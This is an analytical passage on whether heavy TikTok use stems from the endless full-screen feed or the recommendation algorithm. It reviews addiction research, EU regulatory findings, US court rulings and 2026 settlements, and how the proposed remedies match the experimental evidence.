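Even a perfect test of endless scrolling on today's TikTok would not show how much of the effect depends on the recommendation algorithm. In the invented four-case example, an experiment on an app with the strong algorithm would measure a gain of 24 minutes a day from the full-screen feed. Readers might credit the whole gain to design, although 14 of those minutes also depend on the strong algorithm.

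The interface experiments can't be compared directly with those that switched off personalisation, because they tested different products with different users. Removing personalisation cut time spent on the Indian app by 35%, and removing autoplay cut Netflix viewing by under 30%, but neither result shows what the same change would do on the other product. The two percentages also can't be added together, because if the interface and the algorithm strengthen each other, some of the same lost viewing is counted in both.

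Researchers could fill the gap without a platform's help, at least in Europe, where users can turn personalisation off. The Turin team has published the code for its extension. Researchers could randomly assign participants to four groups that use TikTok for a month, with personalisation on or off and with either tapping to play or the normal feed. They could then compare how much tapping reduced viewing with and without personalisation.

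Such a trial would have to be large, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size. The Netflix study, with 76 participants, left a lot of uncertainty about even a single effect. The extension works only in a web browser, whereas most people watch TikTok on their phones. Someone who found tapping tedious could switch to the phone, so the researchers would have to track both devices.

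## Whether heavy use is compulsive

Most experiments that change a feed measure viewing time, which doesn't show whether people wanted to watch that long. People who think that millions of users have lost control will look for the cause in the design or the algorithm, while those who think that most heavy users have a habit, or are enjoying themselves, may see little to explain beyond a product that people like.

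Many users watch more than they would like, and a smaller group has serious trouble stopping, but plenty of heavy users report neither problem. Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of that smaller group. Published estimates range from 2% to 57%, and much of the variation comes from differences in how researchers define the problem and whom they survey.

### How researchers measure compulsive use

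The major diagnostic manuals don't recognise social media addiction, so researchers rely on questionnaires. Studies of short video often adapt the Bergen scale, which psychologists first wrote for Facebook users. It asks how often people:

- spend a lot of time thinking about the app
- feel an urge to use it more and more
- use it to forget personal problems
- try to cut down without success
- become restless or troubled if they can't use it
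- use it so much that it harms their work or studies

Answers to the six questions run from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often). Some researchers add them up, which gives a total from 6 to 30. *Beyond time spent online* does this and treats the totals as self-reported symptoms rather than a diagnosis. Other researchers count someone as addicted if they answer 3 or higher on at least four questions. That threshold is low, because a person can meet it with 14 points out of 30 by giving the middle answer to four questions and the lowest answer to the other two.

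Some questions are better evidence of compulsive use than others. A question about failing to cut down is close to the definition of compulsive use, but one about watching videos to forget a bad day describes something many people do with television.

Usage logs, by contrast, record what someone watched but not what they had intended. The most informative studies link each person's survey answers to their log.

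### The case that many users lose control

Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems surveyed 1,590 regular TikTok users in the United States and Europe for *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (Yang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025). They judged 436 users, or 27%, "highly likely addicted". Among those aged 18 to 24, the share was 39%. Of the 436, 358 met the four-question rule, and the other 78 qualified only because they agreed with the statement "I consider myself addicted to TikTok".

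TikTok lets users download their viewing history, and the researchers paid participants to donate theirs. They received 107 usable records covering 4.2 million views.

| | Highly likely addicted | Moderately likely | Less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| Viewing per day | 87 minutes | 62 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Average session | 8.6 minutes | 7.9 minutes | 8.1 minutes |
| Average gap between sessions | 4.0 hours | 4.7 hours | 9.1 hours |
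| Viewing between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. | 44% | 50% | 51% |
| Videos watched to the end | 29% | 31% | 29% |

People who scored high on the questionnaire watched more. None of its six questions is about viewing time, so this is some evidence that it measures something real. Their sessions were no longer than other people's, and they finished and liked about the same share of videos, but they opened the app more often and did more of their viewing at night.

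The team then trained software to identify the highly likely addicted users from the users' logs. It found fewer than half of them, and a third of the people it picked belonged to another group. It did slightly worse when viewing time was the only input, so viewing time alone is a poor guide to who is likely addicted. The sample is small, and the high-scoring group was younger and had a larger share of female users than the low-scoring one, which could explain some of the differences in the table.

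*Can't Stop Scrolling*, by Wang, Sukiennik and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing, went further and used logs to label people who had never answered a questionnaire. The researchers surveyed 239 users of a Chinese app with nearly 700 million monthly users, and 137 of them (57%) met the four-question rule. They trained a model on the respondents' age, gender and recent viewing, then applied it to a dataset of 10,111 users. The model labelled 6,190 of them (61%) as addicted.

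That number deserves little weight. In tests on the surveyed users, the model was right 67% of the time on average, while calling everyone addicted would have been right 57% of the time. Another model, meant to separate severe from mild addiction, was right 59% of the time, which is worse than calling every case severe (66%). It then labeled 94% of the addicted users as severe. Wang and colleagues also report that addicted users watch for longer, later at night and across a narrower range of topics, but the model used all of these to decide who was addicted. The dataset is better evidence of how heavy users behave than of how many are addicted.

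#### The economics of self-control

Economists study loss of control by offering people a way to limit themselves and observing whether they use it, which relies less on what people say about themselves. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and a self-control problem, in which people use it more than they would have chosen in advance.

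In 2020, researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not TikTok.

To measure habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the paid group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less.

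To measure self-control, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits that most of them couldn't override immediately. Although they weren't paid to, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. By comparison, TikTok measured a drop of only 1.4% among teenagers from its own easily dismissed reminder. Participants would also have given up $4.20 on average to keep the limits for three more weeks, which someone with no self-control problem would have no reason to do.

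Allcott and colleagues then combined the two effects in a model. Weak self-control directly causes the 22 minutes of extra use, but extra use today also strengthens the habit, which raises use tomorrow, and so on until use settles at a higher level. In the long run the 22 minutes become 48, or 31% of the time people spent on these apps.

The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how habits fade, and the participants were volunteers. The surveys also walked them through choosing limits, which probably made the limits more effective than a menu setting would be. Other choices lower the estimate. The researchers assumed that the limits removed self-control problems completely, and weighting the sample to resemble the American population raises the figure.

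No comparable estimate exists for short video. In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) repeat the 31% figure and note that short video has grown dramatically since they collected the data. The share for TikTok could be higher if full-screen feeds are harder to leave than Facebook was in 2020, or lower if people enjoy TikTok more and regret it less.

#### TikTok's 260 videos

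TikTok had determined that a user forms a habit after watching 260 videos, according to Allyn and colleagues' report on the poorly redacted Kentucky complaint that also exposed the company's reminder test. Kentucky's investigators calculated that this could take under 35 minutes with clips as short as 8 seconds, after which an average user "is likely to become addicted to the platform".

The investigators chose the word "addicted", and few people watch only 8-second clips. Zannettou and colleagues found that people watched an average of 107 videos on their first day. At that rate, a typical newcomer would pass 260 on the third day, so almost everyone who keeps the app for a week must pass the threshold, including the many who never report a problem. The number probably marks the point at which people become likely to keep using the app, which any app company would want to know.

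TikTok's own research linked compulsive use to poorer memory, less empathy and more anxiety, and found that it interfered with sleep, work, school and time with loved ones. These findings are correlations, and they come from documents a plaintiff selected. But the documents show that TikTok's staff treated compulsive use as a real problem, distinct from ordinary heavy use.

### How use grows in the first months

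Use of these apps grows after people join, as it should if they form habits. In the histories that Zannettou and colleagues collected, average daily viewing rose from about 29 minutes on a person's first day to more than 50 minutes after 120 active days. The pattern was the same among the roughly one-quarter of participants who had been active for all 120 days, but the sample included nobody who had given up TikTok.

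The Washington Post published a similar analysis of 800 American users in 2025. *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025) reports that light users went from 32 minutes a day to 45 after a week, 54 after a month and 71 after five months. Heavy users stayed at around four hours a day.

Part of the light users' rise may be a statistical illusion. *Analyzing TikTok Usage* (Pasricha, 2025) explains that the Post ranked people by how active they were at the start, so someone with an unusually quiet first week would count as a light user and then appear to watch more after returning to their normal habits. The same effect should have lowered the heavy users' figures, but those didn't fall much.

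Light users also went from opening the app four times a day to eight. Dividing the minutes by the openings gives 8 minutes per visit at the start and about 9 at the end, so nearly all the growth in viewing time came from opening TikTok more often. The highly likely addicted users in the Max Planck study also differed from the others mainly in how often they opened the app.

Growing use doesn't show that anyone has lost control, because better recommendations or videos from friends could also explain it. Similarly, habit as Allcott and colleagues define it harms people only when they also have trouble with self-control.

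### The case for habit and enjoyment

Ian Anderson of the California Institute of Technology and Wendy Wood of the University of Southern California argue that most people who call themselves addicted are wrong. In one of their surveys, described by The Independent, about 18% of 380 American Instagram users, whose average age was 44, felt at least somewhat addicted, but only 2% showed symptoms of addiction. To Vima's *Could it be that we aren't as addicted to social media* gives the corresponding figures for TikTok as 59% and 9%.

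They attribute frequent use mostly to habit. Someone waiting for a bus opens their phone without deciding to, and may do this 20 times a day without craving it or suffering when they can't. Calling it addiction might make things worse. Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think* reports that, among the project's 1,204 adults, people who thought of their use as an addiction tended to feel less control over it. Anderson told Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech* that thinking in terms of habit "helps people make better choices".

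The claim that people overestimate their addiction depends on where researchers draw the line, however.

| Who answered | How researchers counted | Share counted as addicted or at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 380 Instagram users (Anderson and Wood) | Symptoms on a clinical scale | 2% |
| TikTok users (Anderson and Wood) | Symptoms of addiction | 9% |
| 1,590 TikTok users (Yang and colleagues) | Middle answer or higher on four of six questions | 23% |
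| The same 1,590 people | As above, or calling themselves addicted | 27% |
| 239 users of a Chinese app (Wang and colleagues) | Middle answer or higher on four of six questions | 57% |

In the Max Planck survey, 17% of people called themselves addicted, fewer than the 23% who met the four-question rule. By that standard, people underestimate their addiction. Wang and colleagues interviewed 11 adults whom the questionnaire had classed as addicted, and many rejected the label. Some said, "I'm not addicted. I can control myself," and others associated addiction with teenagers. The researchers took this as a lack of insight, but it is at least as plausible that the questionnaire, which classes more than half of its respondents as addicted, is wrong about some of them.

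A strict scale can also miss people. According to a comment in The Independent's report, those who have come to see constant phone-checking as normal are less likely to consider it an impairment.

The data from *Digital Addiction* also support part of the sceptics' case. About 42% of the participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones. In the paper's model, weak self-control accounts for an average of 48 minutes of use a day, but for less than 10 minutes among 22% of people and more than 100 minutes among 13%. The researchers estimate that overuse costs Americans about $20 billion a year. They also report estimates of the value people get from a single platform, which run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, so people can overuse a platform and still be better off for having it.

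#### Laboratory and brain-imaging evidence

*Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* (Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues, 2026) looked for patterns well established in drug addiction. People addicted to a drug tend to want it more and more even as they enjoy it less, and they keep pursuing it after it has become less rewarding.

Participants chose repeatedly whether to make an effort to earn time on TikTok. In one experiment, 95 people were about as willing to work for TikTok as for Netflix. They liked TikTok less, so the gap between wanting and liking came from lower liking, not stronger wanting. In another, 122 people who described themselves as addicted to TikTok were no more willing to work for time on it than 113 people who didn't. The researchers also made TikTok less pleasant by turning it grey and silent, and found no sign that the self-described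 addicts persisted with it in the way drug addicts do.

These results are evidence against the idea that TikTok works on people like a drug, but they are not decisive. The data comparing self-described addicts with other participants were only about 1.5 times more likely if the groups were the same than if they differed. Participants could also open TikTok for free as soon as the study ended, so even a strong craving might not have made them work for a few minutes of it.

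Brain scans are weaker evidence still. Researchers at Zhejiang University scanned students while they watched videos Douyin had personalised for them and generic videos of the kind it shows new users. The personalised videos produced more activity in several regions, including part of the brain's reward system. But money and food also activate that system, as the Yale psychiatrist Marc Potenza points out in Gallagher's article, and one would expect more activity from videos people find more interesting. To show addiction, researchers would need evidence that people struggle to stop.

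### Interface or algorithm?

Most of this research can't separate the effects of the interface from those of the algorithm. Everyone in the Max Planck study used TikTok with the same swipe interface and recommender. Allcott and colleagues limited use of whole apps, not individual features. Anyone who reaches 260 videos has also been exposed to both the interface and the algorithm.

James Roberts and Meredith David, marketing professors at Baylor University, tried to compare the features that keep people watching. In their survey, described in Baylor's *Why TikTok Keeps You Scrolling*, people rated TikTok, Reels and Shorts for effortlessness, accurate recommendations and pleasant surprises. TikTok scored highest on all three. David concluded that effortlessness mattered most, because without it "the other two wouldn't matter as much", which is close to Narayanan's view. Ratings can't show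 this, because a person who loves TikTok will probably rate everything about it highly, and an accurate feed may feel effortless simply because there is less to skip.

When people turned off autoplay on Netflix, their sessions got shorter but they came back about as often. If short-video feeds work the same way, their design mainly affects how long people stay once they have opened the app. Yet the TikTok users who reported the most trouble stood out for how often they opened it. Notifications, boredom or the memory of good videos could all bring someone back, and only the last of these has much to do with the algorithm. Because the Netflix and TikTok findings come from different products and different people, comparing them only suggests what to test.

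Experiments that change one part of the app are more useful. Europeans who switched off TikTok's personalisation reported less problematic use, and people who had to tap to play each clip felt more in control. None of these studies measured both effects on the same people.

The 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues suggests a way to tell addictive features from merely engaging ones. They call a feature addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, even though they use it in the moment. A feature is merely engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more time. By that definition, autoplay looks addictive for the Netflix viewers who planned to leave it off after the study, but not for those who wanted it back.

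Researchers could offer TikTok users the same kind of choice for the coming week, with one price for a feed that stops every 20 videos and another for a feed without personalisation. If many would pay to lose the endless feed but keep their recommendations, that would be good evidence that the interface is what makes their use hard to control.

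## What regulators and courts treat as the cause

European regulators first blamed TikTok's interface and recommender together, then brought a second case over the recommender. American plaintiffs mostly blame the apps' design, partly because free-speech law makes it risky to sue a company over what it chooses to show. Each place's laws make some explanations easier to win with than others, so a legal victory is only limited evidence about what keeps people watching.

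### Europe's case against addictive design

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online.

The European Commission published its first finding on design two years later, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026). It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It argued that by constantly rewarding people with new videos, TikTok fuels the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive behaviour. It didn't estimate how much each feature contributes.

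The Commission only has to show that TikTok failed to assess or reduce the risk adequately, so it can win without establishing whether the interface or the algorithm matters more.

The Commission accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Max Planck survey supports using these signs, since the users with the highest addiction scores opened TikTok more often than others and did more of their viewing at night. The Commission also thought TikTok's time-management tools were too easy to dismiss, and that parental controls took parents too much time and skill to use.

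The Commission said TikTok needed to change the "basic design" of its service, for example by disabling infinite scroll "over time", introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting its recommender. "Over time" could mean phasing out infinite scroll or switching it off once someone has watched for a while.

At the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesperson said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok. He also said that most of TikTok's 170 million EU users are children, which can't be right because only about 80 million people under 18 live in the EU.

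A TikTok spokesperson told Stokel-Walker (2026), for *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that the company would challenge them by every available means.

### Europe's case against the recommender

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission published a second preliminary finding about the feed, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. It concerns "rabbit holes", in which the algorithm recommends more and more videos on a subject someone has shown interest in. The Commission's examples were videos about sadness, isolation and body image.

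Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials said that a "what I eat in a day" video might look harmless alone but do damage as one of hundreds. They had analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They kept their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

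According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission blamed TikTok's algorithm for putting viewing time above people's "choice to see less of certain content". Pressing "Not interested" may therefore not change the feed enough. Kaplan and colleagues' tests partly support this, because watching a topic again sometimes undid some of the button's effect.

The Commission therefore wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences and to stop using viewing time to choose videos. It also wants regular tests of the algorithm and controls that are easier to find.

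In its 2025 report to the EU, TikTok had already rated the risk from several kinds of online engagement "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that the company supported the lower rating with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules. But the main safeguard spaces out similar videos that TikTok allows, so the removal figures can't show whether someone still gets five sad videos in a row.

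TikTok's spokesperson called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted how the platform works (Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*).

This second case is mostly about what people see, while the February case is about whether they can stop. A remedy for one might not help with the other. Masood and colleagues found that people like changes of topic, so a more varied feed could show a teenager fewer dieting videos in a row but still keep them up later at night.

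#### Where the cases and the new laws stand

Both cases were still open in mid-November 2026. TikTok can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before deciding. The Commission could then fine TikTok up to 6% of global turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. The actual fine may be far smaller. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in a transparency case (Tamsut, 2026, *EU says TikTok's 'addictive design' harms children*). In July 2026, the Commission also issued a separate preliminary finding about TikTok's protection of minors.

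Two forthcoming EU laws could go further. The Commission proposed the KIDS Act in September 2026. According to Martin, it would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, and officials said this provision came directly from the TikTok investigation. The Digital Fairness Act may require companies to give consumers an effective way to turn off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, according to Isola. Both laws were still forthcoming as of 16 November, according to Dittmer, and neither can bind platforms until the European Parliament and the member states agree on it.

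The KIDS Act provision would constrain the algorithm, but only for children. The Digital Fairness Act would let consumers in general change the interface, though they would have to look for the control.

### Rules that require an off switch

The EU and China already require platforms to let people turn off personalisation. Article 38 of the DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. Platforms may keep the personalised version as the default.

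China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to offer either an option that doesn't use personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off, which must take effect immediately. The rules also forbid algorithms that induce addiction in users, a much broader requirement that is harder to check.

In November 2024 Chinese regulators began a campaign against "information cocoons", their term for feeds that narrow what people see. Douyin responded with a tool that lets users review what they recently watched and adjust their preferences (Dou, 2025, *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*), but an official at the regulator complained that such features were not working well enough.

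Letting people turn off personalized recommendations can reduce compulsive use only if they choose a duller feed and stick with it. Europeans have had this option since 2023, and the European Commission still considered TikTok's design addictive in 2026, but that doesn't show that the option is ineffective for the people who use it.

### Why American courts separate design from speech

An American who says an app injured them can sue over its design, as they might sue over a car with a dangerous fuel tank. But two laws make it hard to sue over the videos. Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The First Amendment protects publishers' decisions about what to include, such as a newspaper's choice of letters to the editor.

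Recommendation algorithms are hard to classify as either design or publishing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state limits on how platforms moderate posts, the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of its feed as protected speech when the curation applied the company's own standards. In a footnote, the Court left open whether the same holds for algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online". Much of the litigation against TikTok now depends on that question.

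Illinois sued TikTok in October 2024, when thirteen other states brought similar cases. Zhao's *TikTok After Moody*, a note by a Harvard Law School student who sides with the states, describes how Illinois drafted its complaint to fit the exception. The state alleged that the recommender learns only from how people interact with videos and gives no weight to the videos' features, such as their subject. On that account, TikTok expresses no opinion when it recommends a boxing clip, because it is only predicting that this person will watch.

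TikTok asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its recommendations are protected speech. The judge refused on 12 June 2025. A New York judge had already refused a similar request, and a North Carolina judge did the same in August, writing that a reasonable person would see the feed as reflecting the user's choices rather than ByteDance's "own creative expression". Zhao counts at least ten attorneys general who have defeated such motions from TikTok.

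These were early rulings on motions to dismiss, when a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true. Illinois may struggle to prove them. TikTok says publicly that captions, sounds and hashtags influence its recommendations, and it replaces videos that are too similar to those next to them in the feed. If a court decides that these choices reflect the company's own standards, the exception might not apply. The legal scholars Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, whom Zhao cites, think the number of algorithms that fit the exception is "probably close to nil".

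The legal scholar Jack Balkin raises a different objection, arguing that maximising engagement is itself a human goal, so an algorithm that pursues it still expresses something. Zhao replies that this argument is too broad, because even a feed that shows the newest post first could count as speech if its designer said that relevance was the message. Zhao's reply seems partly right, but TikTok's ranking involves many more choices than sorting by date.

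The footnote also creates a bad incentive. A company that only maximises engagement has the weakest claim to free-speech protection, and demoting sad videos to protect its users would strengthen that claim. If TikTok made such judgements, as a state might want, it would have a better defence when that state sued.

Judges in California, Kentucky and Massachusetts have relied on a simpler argument, that the lawsuits attack design features and not the content of particular videos. In a related California case, the judge wrote that features like endless scroll allegedly harm people "regardless of the nature of the third-party content viewed". This reasoning is close to Narayanan's explanation of TikTok's appeal, though no judge has tested that explanation.

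It also gives the states a reason to understate the algorithm's role. An endless feed of dull videos wouldn't keep many people up at night, so the harm probably depends on what the feed shows. The states could still win, because American courts usually ask whether a defect contributed substantially to an injury rather than whether it was the only cause. But lawyers will tend to emphasise whichever part of the feed the law allows them to attack.

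### The American verdicts and settlements of 2026

No jury had ruled on a state's claims against TikTok by November. The company had settled one American case by early February, according to Stokel-Walker's article. Alabama's case, which was to be the first state case against TikTok to reach trial, ended in a settlement.

| 2026 | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico against Meta | A jury found Meta liable for $375 million |
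| 25 March | An individual against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | A jury found both liable for defective design |
| 21 August | US government against TikTok, on children's privacy | TikTok agreed to pay $400 million |
| 26 August | 47 states, Washington DC and three territories against Meta | Meta agreed to pay at least $12 billion and change its apps for teenagers |
| September | Alabama against TikTok | TikTok agreed to pay $116.2 million, with up to $183.8 million more |

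Only some of these cases are relevant to why feeds are hard to stop watching. The New Mexico jury's verdict concerned Instagram recommending potential abusers' accounts to minors. The federal settlement resolved claims about children's data (Justice Department, 2026).

The Los Angeles verdict is more relevant. The plaintiff said Meta's and Google's platforms had harmed her mental health as a child, and the jury found their design defective. On 9 June the judge refused the companies a new trial, rejecting their Section 230 defence because the verdict was based on design features, not content. The jury had to decide whether the products had harmed one person, and a different plaintiff might lose on the same design evidence. It did not measure how much longer autoplay or a better algorithm makes people watch.

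#### Meta's settlement

Meta settled with the states less than ten days into a trial in Oakland, and admitted no wrongdoing. *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) lists the main changes for users under 18. Teenagers get at most two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting. Meta will also block their access from midnight to 6 a.m., stop sending push notifications while they are at school, and offer them a feed without personalisation.

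In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Stanford researcher Jennifer King says the settlement doesn't deal with infinite scroll. An independent auditor will get access to Meta's internal data, but the states may have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so the public might never learn whether the settlement's changes work.

About $5 billion of the possible $17.1 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and payments. If they do, Meta will also lengthen the night-time block and tighten the daily limit. Whatever Meta's motives, this condition is sensible, because if only Instagram shut at midnight, a teenager could just open TikTok. When TikTok briefly went offline in the United States, much of the freed time went to Meta's apps.

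Texas settled separately for $1 billion, while New Mexico and Florida stayed out. Individuals and school districts can also continue their own cases against Meta.

#### TikTok's settlement with Alabama

TikTok's settlement with Alabama includes age verification and limits on teenagers' use, according to Law360's *TikTok To Pay At Least $100M, Curb Teen Use In Alabama Deal*. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls TikTok's product commitments "pretty weak" compared with Meta's, although the two agreements sometimes share the same wording. Alabama will collect a second payment only if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. European officials told reporters that their November case went further into the recommendation system than this settlement does.

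Keller also objects to states making these rules through private settlements. She argues that settlements let officials obtain changes that the First Amendment would prevent them from imposing by law, and that the public, including teenagers, has no real chance to challenge them. The First Amendment also helps explain the choice of remedies. A state that limits hours can say it is regulating a product, but one that tells TikTok which videos to recommend invites a free-speech lawsuit.

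### Do the remedies match the experiments?

The remedies with the most legal support are not always those with the most evidence behind them.

| Remedy | Who wants it | Closest experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| End infinite scroll | European Commission | Page breaks on TikTok's website had no clear effect on people's sense of control |
| Stop using viewing time to choose videos | European Commission | No published test |
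| Feed without personalisation, as an option | EU and Chinese law; Meta settlement | People used their apps less or felt more in control, at least while the setting was off |
| Daily limit that only a parent can change | Meta settlement | Limits that adults chose for themselves cut use by 16% |
| Break prompts | European Commission; Meta settlement | TikTok's own dismissible reminder cut teenagers' use by about 1.4% |

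Infinite scroll is the Commission's leading example, but there is little direct evidence that it lengthens sessions. The Turin experiment with page breaks was small, and the researchers ended every session, so there was no way to tell whether page breaks made people stop sooner. Removing infinite scroll might still shorten sessions a great deal.

It may also do little to reduce how often people open the app, which the Commission highlighted as a sign of compulsive use. Sending fewer notifications seems more promising, though nobody has published a test of this on a short-video app.

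Meta's daily limit should work better than a reminder, because a teenager can't dismiss it. But two hours is generous. Teenagers in TikTok's own test averaged 108.5 minutes a day, so a two-hour limit on that app would restrict only those who use it more than average. It would also miss anyone who uses the app compulsively for an hour a day. The night-time block addresses lost sleep more directly, provided that teenagers don't get around it with a false age or another app.

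#### What would happen without viewing time?

The earlier example of TikTok's leaked formula shows what the Commission's November proposal could do. With playing time in the formula, the dog video scored 14.3 and the recipe 11.6, so the dog video came first. Without playing time, the dog video would score 2.3 and the recipe 2.6, so the recipe would come first. If the company also had to drop the "play" term, because it too records viewing, the scores would be 0.5 and 1.4. Viewers would see more videos that they press "like" on and fewer that they only watch.

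The recommender would also lose most of its data. TikTok users like roughly 5% of the videos they see, so someone who sees 400 videos a day would give the system about 20 likes in place of 400 watch times. Its predictions would probably get worse, at least until people got used to giving more feedback. It is uncertain whether people would watch less, but time in the app rose by 1.5% when Kuaishou's engineers rewarded their model only for predicted viewing, so removing that reward could plausibly lower it.

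Under the proposal, explicit signals could still lead people into the same rabbit hole, because someone preoccupied with losing weight may press "like" on diet videos as readily as they watch them. An order that restricted only the use of watch time would also leave platforms free to use skips, replays and completed views, which reveal much the same thing.

### Changing one part of a coupled system

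Most of the American remedies leave both the full-screen feed and the default algorithm in place. The EU's two cases could change both, though possibly at different times. The effect of changing one first depends on whether the feed and the algorithm strengthen each other or partly substitute for each other.

The first column below comes from the earlier invented example, in which the interface and the algorithm strengthen each other. The second column differs only in its starting point.

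| Minutes of use per day | Parts strengthen each other | Parts replace each other |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 50 | 31 |
| Menu feed, same algorithm | 26 | 26 |
| Same full-screen feed, weaker algorithm | 30 | 30 |
| Both change | 20 | 20 |

If the full-screen feed and the algorithm strengthen each other, changing either one achieves most of what changing both would. Replacing the feed with a menu cuts 24 minutes and weakening the algorithm cuts 20, while doing both cuts 30. A regulator who added the separate results would expect a cut of 44 minutes. Weakening the algorithm would also look ineffective if it came second, because it would then cut only 6 minutes instead of 20.

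If the interface and the algorithm can replace each other, changing only one does very little, because the other still keeps people watching nearly as well. Changing the interface would cut 5 minutes and changing the algorithm would cut 1, but changing both would cut 11. A regulator who tried one change and gave up after seeing almost no effect would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Companies would also adapt. A platform that could no longer use viewing time as a signal might redesign its screen to collect more likes, so the first months after a change might be a poor guide to its lasting effect.

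The Commission already wants TikTok to test its algorithm regularly. It could ask the company to randomly assign users to four groups, which would get one change, the other, both or neither, and to publish each group's minutes of use, night-time viewing and how often they open the app. No published experiment has made this comparison, and the Commission could see the results before deciding which changes to require for everyone.
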